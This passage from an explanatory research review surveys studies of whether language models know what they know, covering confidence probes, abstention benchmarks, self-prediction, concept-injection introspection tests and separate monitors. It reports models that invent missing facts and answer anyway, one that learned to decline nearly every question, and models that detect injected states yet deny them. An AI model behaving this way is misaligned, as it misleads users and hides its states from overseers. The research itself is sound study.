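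When the researchers asked for a percentage, the estimates had almost no relation to the models' accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). They then gave each model a small set of additional weights and a linear probe, a formula that turns the network's internal activity into a single number, and trained both to predict the model's accuracy. On topics left out of the training data, the correlation rose to 0.73, and every model improved.

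The two figures aren't a pure before-and-after comparison, because one comes from a written percentage and the other from a probe. The researchers also gave every model the question as raw text, without the conversational format assistants are trained on, which may have made the written percentages worse. The more important result is what the confidence tracked after training.

Yax and colleagues compared it with two quantities. One was accuracy, which they defined as the probability the model gave to the right option. The other was output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option:

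output consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. The result is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives one option all of it. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its output consistency is 0.88, whichever option gets the 97%. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

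For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, trained confidence on medical questions correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was much too high on many questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong option. The model also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although it did worse than that on many questions. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84).

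The result seems to depend on how similar the test questions were to the training data. The medical test covered eye disease, skin and physiology, none of which the model had trained on. The arithmetic test covered multiplication by a single digit, and the training data included harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions. When the researchers trained models on arithmetic and tested them on medicine or science, confidence again followed output consistency. They also measured how similar each test question was to its nearest neighbours in the training data. The less similar it was, the more closely confidence followed output consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

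The two kinds of confidence also developed at different times. On science and medicine questions, the models' confidence began to track how consistent their answers were early in training. With more training, it came to match their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to new topics. Yax and colleagues describe this later stage as a model learning its own record on familiar questions, much as an outside observer could.

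The researchers repeated the experiment with a probe in the middle of the network, because the first probe might have found output consistency only because it sat at the end, where the model is about to choose an answer. Confidence still followed output consistency, but the overall correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and confidence's closer match to accuracy on arithmetic mostly disappeared.

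Suppose the medical machine in the earlier example makes 20 mistakes. When it is asked the same question repeatedly, its answers vary on eight of them, but it gives the same wrong answer every time on the other 12. Confidence based on output consistency could mark the eight as doubtful, but it would miss the 12 because their answers never change.

Yax and colleagues think a model may be unable to detect such errors itself. It may hold a falsehood learned from its training text as firmly as a truth, and it has only its own beliefs to check against. They add that people may be in a similar position, citing a 2021 experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

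The experiment doesn't establish this for models in general. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, the questions were multiple-choice, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that can work through a problem or look something up could discover that a firm belief is false. Output consistency is also harder to interpret for longer answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger models often wrote several different programs that solved the same problem, so varied output did not always mean the model was unsure.

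### Training models to report what they know

Yax and colleagues used a probe to read the confidence they had trained, and their training left the modified network unable to answer questions. Park and colleagues wanted models that could still answer questions and also report correctly, in words, whether they knew the answer.

Researchers made many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, and tested the copies on trivia. A copy got one point for each right answer and another for correctly reporting, "yes" or "no", whether it knew the answer. The researchers shifted the model's weights towards those of the best-scoring copies, then repeated the process. The points for right answers were necessary. When the researchers rewarded only correct reports, the model in one run learned to answer "I don't know" to nearly every question and to report, truthfully, that it did not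 know.

The method worked on five small models. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the separation between right and wrong answers, measured by d′ on the "yes" and "no" reports, rose from 0.29 to 1.02. This d′ is somewhat sensitive to a model's tendency to say "yes", but the area under the curve also rose, from 0.60 to 0.75.

Park and colleagues also compared their method with training that aims at calibration. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the results were:

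| Training | Calibration error | d′ of reports | Area under the curve | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 43% |
| For calibration | 8% | 0.43 | 0.70 | 42% |
| Park and colleagues' method | Not given | 0.93 | 0.75 | 42% |

Training for calibration removed nine-tenths of the calibration error but made the model only slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. R-Tuning, which teaches models to decline questions outside their knowledge, raised its target score from 15% to 93%. But the d′ of the model's reports fell from 0.44 to −0.24, meaning that the model became slightly more likely to claim knowledge when it was wrong than when it was right. The model's trivia accuracy also fell by half. An improvement in one of these measures doesn't imply an improvement in the others.

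The gains from Park and colleagues' method carried over to three other collections of factual questions and to questions in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, although all the training was in English. They also carried over to facts the researchers had invented so that a model couldn't rely on familiar questions. After the 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned these facts, training it on reports about ordinary trivia raised its d′ on the invented facts from 0.20 to 0.65. Its reports therefore probably drew on something about its present state.

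Yax and colleagues found that accurate self-prediction stays close to the training data, which may seem to conflict with this result. Both can be right if what transferred in Park and colleagues' models was a sense of output consistency. A model will tend to answer a question about an invented fact more consistently if it has learned that fact. Park and colleagues did not measure output consistency, so their experiments can't show whether their models still claim to know answers they consistently get wrong.

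The researchers' training did change the models' behavior somewhat. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, an instruction the models had never been trained on. After the training, the 3-billion-parameter model's choice between answering and declining matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%.

### Doubts that don't change the answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some lack necessary details, such as "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight. Others rest on false assumptions, have no known answer or concern events after the model's training. A model passed if it declined, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem.

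Results for 20 models varied widely, with some models scoring nearly perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer but close to zero on a set of medical questions. Making a model larger hardly helped, as the average rate of abstention stayed almost the same across versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues expected that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, might be better at noticing a missing fact. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and reduced it even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. Letting the models reason longer improved their accuracy on answerable problems but generally made them abstain less. The chains of thought often included a statement that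 something was missing, but the model then invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one family of models through its training stages. Abstention fell in the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. Like most benchmarks, this kind of reward gives no credit for "I don't know". The drop is some of the best evidence for Kalai and colleagues' view of incentives.

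The figures warrant some caution. The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, and another language model, which agreed with human judges 88% of the time, decided which responses counted as abstaining. Many of the questions test something other than self-knowledge. The dog's weight is missing from the question, so a model can notice the gap without knowing anything about itself. By contrast, a model has to recognise the limits of its own memory to decline to give Kalai's birthday.

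The benchmark's results don't show whether a model that answers failed to notice the problem or noticed it and answered anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in five small reasoning models. They gave the models mathematical questions that were unanswerable, for example because a key number had been deleted, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a question lacked information. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the questions.

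The models failed either by making up the missing information and solving the resulting problem, or by repeating the same reasoning until they ran out of space. On a problem that used an undefined operation, one model kept suggesting that information might be missing but never concluded that it was.

The researchers interrupted these chains of thought and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model then correctly answered "I don't know". The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' internal activity to distinguish answerable problems from unanswerable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were right more than 80% of the time, far more often than the models abstained on unanswerable problems.

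A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so this doesn't prove that the models "knew" the problems were unanswerable in any fuller sense. Some of the other evidence is even weaker, because at each interruption the researchers also asked the model to explain why the problem was unanswerable, which told it that the problem was unanswerable. The model's responses when asked for an answer are more convincing, since it could have given a number.

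The most direct evidence that the signal was usable comes from a system the researchers built to monitor it and prompt the model to stop. With this system, the model that had abstained on 17% of unanswerable problems abstained on 61%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by only about one percentage point. These models lacked a reliable connection between the signal and the decision to answer.

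### How newer models compare

Most of these measurements come from models that are now well behind the best. *AbstentionBench* tested GPT-4o, o1 and other models from the same period, and Kadavath and colleagues' models are older. The three commercial models that Park and colleagues tested date from late 2025. One can calculate from their figures how many of its mistakes each model would have warned a user about by saying it did not know.

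| Model | Trivia accuracy | Questions it said it did not know | Share of its mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 7% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 4% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 18% | 48% |

All three did better than chance, since picking 18% of the questions at random would catch only about 18% of the mistakes. But even Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about half of its mistakes unmarked, and it then correctly answered 82% of the questions it had said it did not know. Gemini was almost exactly as accurate as Claude but caught a quarter as many of its own mistakes.

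The models reported only "yes" or "no", and a finer scale might have revealed more. They also reported without seeing their answers. Models that check their finished answers, as Kadavath and colleagues' models did, might catch more errors.

Some of the older findings are more likely than others to apply to today's models. The percentages in *AbstentionBench* could easily be out of date, because developers can train directly on unanswerable questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention just by changing the instructions. Kalai and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a model's size, so it should apply wherever developers still train and compare models on tests that give no credit for answering "I don't know". The difference between Gemini and Claude is also a reason not to infer newer models' self-knowledge from their accuracy.

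It is harder to predict whether stronger models will still fail to detect their most consistent errors. More knowledge would remove many of those errors, and reasoning might expose others. But if most of the remaining errors are ones the model makes every time, its confidence could become less useful for finding them even as its answers improve. Testing this would require measuring the consistency and accuracy of a frontier model's answers separately, as Yax and colleagues did with small models.

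## Do models read their own states or infer them from outside?

When a language model correctly predicts that it will get a question wrong, it may have detected something about its own state. But it may have based the prediction only on the question. For example, hardly anyone would know the exact length of an obscure song, so anyone who read a question asking for it could have made the same prediction.

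This outside-observer objection applies to much of the evidence that models know what they know. The two models that Kadavath and colleagues compared had only a slight advantage in recognising what they themselves knew. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage in two more recent models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which were about equally good at predicting whether an answer was right, whichever of them had given it.

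Even a prediction that fits only one model might not come from looking inward. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites a case study in which the mechanism for recognising a familiar name seemed to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. A model might therefore predict that it can answer a question because it recognises a name, without checking whether it can retrieve the facts.

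Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) also cites work by Asher Koriat suggesting that people's sense of how well they have memorised something can come from how familiar it feels rather than from the memory itself.

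Researchers disagree about what counts as introspection in a model. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) requires only that the model accurately describes an internal state and that the state helps cause the description. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this standard is too weak. Suppose a model rereads an erratic story it has just written and concludes that its temperature setting is high. The temperature did help cause the report, but any reader could have reached the same conclusion. The paper therefore requires privileged access, meaning that the model's method must be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes no more computation. In the paper's experiments, models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted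 other models'.

### Games that reward self-knowledge

Animals can't describe their thoughts, so researchers let them opt out of difficult trials, as the dolphin Natua could with its third lever. Robert Hampton titled his 2001 paper on such evidence *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Carruthers have shared Fleming's doubt that opting out shows metacognition. Singh and colleagues think progress in this debate ultimately required evidence from animals' brains as well as their behaviour.

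Ackerman adapted these tests because a language model can imitate the large amount of introspective writing in its training text. In the Delegate Game, the model first sees 50 questions and which of them a teammate got right. It then decides whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. The team tries to get as many right as possible, so the model should answer the questions it can and pass the rest to the teammate.

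Ackerman had already recorded which questions each model got right on its own. To separate self-knowledge from question difficulty, Ackerman controlled for factors such as topic, human difficulty ratings and question length, and for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still tended to keep, rather than delegate, the questions they had got right, but the correlation was weak, at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Delegation correlated more strongly with how uncertain a model had been between the options when it first answered, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model.

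A model could answer instead of delegating just because one answer is more probable than the option to delegate, without monitoring its own state. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again later if it chose to answer. The effect became smaller but generally remained.

The models also relied on how the questions looked, which sometimes led them to delegate poorly. Several delegated more often when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

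The Delegate Game tests whether models "know that they know", as Ackerman puts it. A second game tests whether they "know what they know", meaning whether they can anticipate the answer they would give. People can have the first ability without the second, as when someone with a word on the tip of their tongue is sure they know it but can't produce it.

In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman shows a model a question it has answered before, hides its answer, tells it that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. A model that can anticipate its original answer can avoid it. For comparison, Ackerman also tells models that their answer was lost in transmission and asks them to choose again.

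Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best changed only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman checked whether the models might be choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to their choices. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 had results that none of these strategies could explain on both question sets.

Neither game fully rules out that a model succeeds by inference, as an outside observer could. Two questions can match on all of Ackerman's controls even if one concerns a name that is rare in every model's training data. In the Second Chance Game, an observer could work out the most likely answer and avoid it. A stronger test would compare the model's predictions with those of an actual observer.

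### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about their responses to imaginary prompts. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its response would be if the prompt were "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would have written "Fuji" should answer "u", without writing out any reasoning first.

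Before training, models were poor at predicting their own behaviour. The researchers then trained one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour. Both had to predict the first model's behaviour on new tasks. If the first model could learn about itself only from the examples, it should have had no consistent advantage over the second.

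| Model to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

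In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. This changed how it behaved on other prompts too. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model relying on a fixed record of its past behaviour should have matched the old behaviour more often.

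The models' ability to predict their own behavior was narrow. They could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would give in when a user challenged their answer. Llama predicted its own response correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

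Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model may begin to compute its response to the imaginary prompt and then read off the second character. This would explain why long responses were too hard, since a model can't compute a whole film review before writing its first word. People may do something similar when they imagine hearing a joke to find out whether they would laugh. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would involve privileged access, but they don't think it requires the model to represent anything about its own states.

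Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. They argue that a fair test needs an observer as similar as possible to the model. GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two had learned different things, and a near-copy of Llama might have predicted it as well as Llama predicted itself.

They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", they measured each model's preference directly:

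direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model can introspect, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a near-copy.

On 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough for a difference to show, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Models that were more similar predicted each other's preferences somewhat better, but a model had no further advantage in predicting its own. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result, including on random strings of words that have no correct continuation. The models did well on ordinary grammar questions, so misunderstanding the task doesn't fully explain the negative result.

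Both results could be right, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. Training might teach a model to simulate itself when it otherwise would not. But Binder and colleagues did not use near-copies as observers, so similarity is still a good explanation of their main result. It could also explain the experiment with changed behaviour, because no other model was as similar to the altered GPT-4o as it was to itself.

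Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, on claims about their own behaviour and each other's. Training improved their predictions considerably, but each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models. But the other models came from different families, so similarity could account for some of this advantage too.

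### Reporting chosen patterns of activity

A different approach is to ask a model about its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and learn to regulate it.

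The researchers chose a direction in a model's activation space and measured how far the model's activations pointed that way as it read a set of sentences. The sentences described actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and some of the actions were morally wrong. The researchers labelled each sentence high or low on this measure, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Models could often predict the labels, which the researchers took as evidence that models can monitor their activations.

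The labels come from inside the model, but an outside observer may still be able to work them out. If the chosen direction roughly separates right actions from wrong ones, anyone could learn the labels by reading the examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each word before the network has processed it in context. These classifiers predicted labels of this kind at least as well as the model did.

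Singh and colleagues then shuffled the original right-or-wrong labels before choosing the direction, so that the direction no longer matched any obvious feature of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the model infers its states as an outside observer would. But it also doesn't show that models lack all access to their activations, since they might have access only to directions that are meaningful to them. Ji-An and colleagues had concluded that models can monitor only a limited "metacognitive space".

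Singh and colleagues raised the same objection to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, 2026). In that study, the prompt contradicted something the model knew, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model then rated how strongly each of the two beliefs was active inside it, on a three-level scale. Classifiers that saw only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models. On one measure for Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%.

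Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also altered the model's internal state without changing the text, and its reports changed, which shows that the state affects the report. Singh and colleagues reply that a model might calculate its report from the two names, and that altering the state might simply have disturbed this calculation.

Ji-An and colleagues found that models could also move their activations in a requested direction to some extent. But a model can do this just by writing a different kind of sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) concluded that the earlier positive results don't rule out such superficial explanations. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities. The model may choose sentences using what the conversation reveals about the score, choose them by consulting its own activations, or change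 how it processes a sentence regardless of who wrote it. If a different model writes the sentences, the model under test can't be choosing them by consulting its own activations. The experiments found only limited control.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, found a way to give a model an internal state that no reader of the conversation could know about. To plant the concept of bread, for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result is a vector v that roughly represents bread. Lindsey then added it to the model's activations h in another conversation, with a strength α:

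h′ = h + α × v

In that conversation, the model had read that researchers might inject a "thought" into it. Lindsey asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. By Lindsey's definition, a model's answer demonstrates introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The model describes its state correctly.
- **Grounding.** The state causes the description, so a different state would have led to a different description.
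- **Internality.** The model doesn't learn about the state from its own output. A model that notices its obsession with bread after writing three sentences about bread would fail this criterion.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers that it is in the state before reporting it. An injection might make "love" the most likely next word, so that a model answering "What are you thinking about?" writes "love" without having registered anything about itself.

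The question about detecting a thought provides indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. Injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread", but Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released Claude models reported one in 100 trials, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. Some failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", for example, one response denied any injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

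The model could not have detected the injection by reading the text, as an outside observer would, because the text was the same with and without the injection. The injection might still have made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

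In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's response, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept afterwards did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to have used some information about its earlier state, though the reasons it gave were the kind Nisbett and Wilson warned about.

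### What the models detect

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of its usable responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the 30 to 50 trials without one.

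When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept less, especially when the injection was in a later layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something unusual has happened but not what, and that their correct guesses come from the injection pushing them towards the right word. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson argue that people really do sense that something is going on but invent the explanation afterwards.

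This replication also found more bias than Lindsey had. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one of the better layers, it reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so bias doesn't explain the whole effect at those layers, though it might in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections shifted small models towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on the question about injections as on factual questions whose answer was "no", across 40 combinations of layer and strength.

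*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies features in Gemma 3 27B that respond to a disturbance soon after it happens. These early features suppress other features, called gates, which otherwise make the model answer "no". Different concepts activate different early features, but they all act on the same set of gates.

Another experiment tested whether some concepts simply point in a "yes" direction. If so, adding the difference between two concepts, A − B, and adding its opposite, B − A, should not both make the model report an injection. But both did for 23% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, so a single "yes" direction can't be the whole explanation.

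The ability to detect injections appeared only after pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. In OLMo, another model, the ability emerged when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Some later training may also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 11% to 64% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. They suggest that models learn to deny having internal states and so fail to report what they detect.

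Other evidence also suggests that models detect more than they report. In trials where models denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed this signal. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs of detection in Qwen-32B's output probabilities, even though they had injected the concept only during an earlier turn of the conversation. The results depended heavily on the prompt. Adding a document about introspection helped Qwen but lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

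Singh and colleagues agree that these experiments require privileged access, but object that a model might be reacting to anything unusual rather than specifically to a change in its internal state. To test this, they added trials without injections in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

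This shows that the models could not tell where a disturbance came from, but they may still have been able to detect one inside themselves. A person with a fever can notice that something is wrong without knowing whether the cause is an infection or the heat. Singh and colleagues accept that a real self-monitor might detect something without identifying its source, and they don't conclude that the models lack introspection.

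Singh and colleagues' deeper objection is that introspection in the strong sense requires second-order computation, in which the system represents something about its own representations. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number exceeded a threshold. It would detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself. Detection scores alone cannot distinguish this program from a real self-monitor, so Singh and colleagues also want evidence about the mechanism.

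*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) rejects the contrast between introspection and anomaly detection. It counts detecting an internal change as introspective access if the model's report of the change meets Lindsey's criteria, so the dispute is partly about how to define introspection. Macar and colleagues' circuit is more complicated than a single threshold, but it might still be just a complex anomaly detector.

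Models can also learn to detect injections. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) checked its method on a model trained to do this, which achieved a close to perfect d′ of 5.15 on directions it had not trained on. But Singh and colleagues point out that such training may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability.

These experiments are only indirectly relevant to a doctor who wants to know which of a machine's answers to check. They show that a model can sometimes report an internal state that no reader of the conversation could know about. But researchers planted that state, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism responds when a model is about to make an ordinary mistake. In tests that do concern ordinary mistakes, such as Ackerman's, it is hardest to rule out that an outside observer could do as well as the model.

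### Self-monitoring and consciousness

Some theories connect this kind of self-monitoring with consciousness. According to higher-order theories, which the philosopher David Rosenthal helped develop, a mental state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, draws on several scientific theories to list indicators that an AI system might be conscious, including metacognitive monitoring.

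Whether introspection matters for consciousness depends on which theory is right. Lindsey notes that it may be irrelevant on theories that give biology an important role. Lindsey describes higher-order theories as making self-representation necessary for consciousness but perhaps not sufficient, while Lederman and Mahowald say it may be sufficient on Rosenthal's version. Lindsey also distinguishes access consciousness (information being available for reasoning and report) from phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience). The injection experiments are arguably evidence of access consciousness, but they don't directly address subjective experience.

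A higher-order theorist would also need to know what the model represents about itself. A signal that something is unusual differs from a thought about thinking of bread, and Lederman and Mahowald take no position on whether such a signal would be enough. The models' own descriptions don't help much. Claude Opus 4.1 called one injected thought "overly intense", but Lindsey could verify only that it had detected the injection and named the concept. The rest may have been an embellishment suggested by the prompt.

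## How could a machine be built to monitor and steer its own thinking?

Most language models that researchers have examined contain some signal that separates their right answers from their wrong ones, but many answer as if they had no such signal. The four main ways to make a machine use this signal differ in where the monitoring happens and what it changes.

| Method | What does the monitoring | What the monitoring changes |
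|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor | A second program that watches the first | The first program's next step, or what it learns |
| Deciding when to think | An estimate of what more computation is worth | How long the machine thinks before acting |
| Rewarding accurate confidence | The model itself, after training | The confidence it reports |
| Prompting and scaffolding | The model, following instructions as it runs | The text it reasons from |

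### A separate monitor

Engineers were building separate monitors long before language models. Many belonged to cognitive architectures, which are blueprints for a general mind with parts for perception, memory, learning and choosing actions. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) surveyed 84 of these architectures. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about a third of such architectures use metacognition.

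Nolte and colleagues reviewed 36 architectures that keep a record of their own earlier thinking. In their example, a household robot has planned when to wash the laundry and hang it out to dry. If the forecast changes to rain, the robot can look up which of its decisions relied on the old forecast and revise only those. But it is hard to say which designs work best, because the field has no shared benchmarks and designers have often started again from human psychology instead of building on each other's systems.

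Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, proposed a simple monitor that could be added to many kinds of system. They wanted to prevent failures like that of a driverless car in a DARPA race, which kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't see. The car had no way to register that it was supposed to be moving forward and wasn't. Their "metacognitive loop" has three steps:

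1. **Note an anomaly.** The system records what it expects to happen and compares this with what does happen.
2. **Assess it.** The system looks for a match in a list of known types of anomaly.
3. **Guide a response.** The system chooses a remedy for that type of anomaly, carries it out and checks whether it worked. If nothing on the list matches, the system can ask for help, try things at random, put the task aside or give up.

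For example, suppose an agent expects to meet someone for lunch at noon. At noon the other person isn't there, which contradicts the expectation. The agent classifies this as a missed appointment, and the first remedy on its list is to phone the person.

Anderson and Perlis tested the loop on a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The learner moved around a grid of 64 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 moves, the researchers abruptly changed the size of the rewards. The bigger the change, the worse an ordinary learner did afterwards. When the change was large, a learner with a crude monitor, which made it start from scratch after three violated expectations, did better than the ordinary one.

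A more careful monitor tracked the average reward per move, the time between rewards and the reward in each square. If rewards took longer to arrive, it first treated this as a sign that the learner was going round in circles and made it explore more. If that didn't help, or if the rewards were far from their expected sizes, it made the learner start again. This version did best overall but underperformed after medium-sized changes, perhaps because those are the hardest to classify as either a local problem or a new environment.

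The loop can detect that something has gone wrong without understanding the task, but only when the failure violates an expectation. A medical machine that gives a wrong diagnosis and receives no information about what happened to the patient would have no anomaly to note.

*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model version, in which a small model with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters supervises a reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion. Before the reasoner starts, the small model writes out what the problem gives and asks for, rates its difficulty, and chooses a strategy and a limit on the number of steps. While the reasoner works, a program counts certain words in its text. Frequent use of "wait" or "alternatively", for example, may mean that the reasoner keeps changing its approach. If the count is too high, or if too long has passed since the last check, the small model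 looks for errors. If it finds one, the system inserts the small model's advice into the reasoner's text. When the reasoner reaches its step limit, the system inserts a statement that the reasoner has finished thinking, which forces it to answer.

With the smallest monitor, the 14-billion-parameter reasoner's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 84.0% to 85.7%, and the amount of text fell by a third. Dong and colleagues then removed one stage at a time:

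| | Accuracy on school problems | Tokens | Accuracy on harder problems | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner alone | 94.2% | 2,129 | 93.5% | 3,844 |
| Full system | 95.9% | 691 | 94.5% | 2,903 |
| Without planning | 95.7% | 983 | 94.2% | 3,307 |
| Without checks during reasoning | 94.5% | 650 | 93.8% | 2,770 |
| Without forced stopping | 95.8% | 971 | 94.4% | 3,096 |

Most of the accuracy gain disappeared without the checks, so the monitoring seems to have done more than save time. But the differences are only one or two percentage points, and the monitor reads the reasoner's text rather than its internal states. The system that made small reasoning models abstain more often on unanswerable problems did use internal states, by reading the models' activations.

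### Deciding when to think

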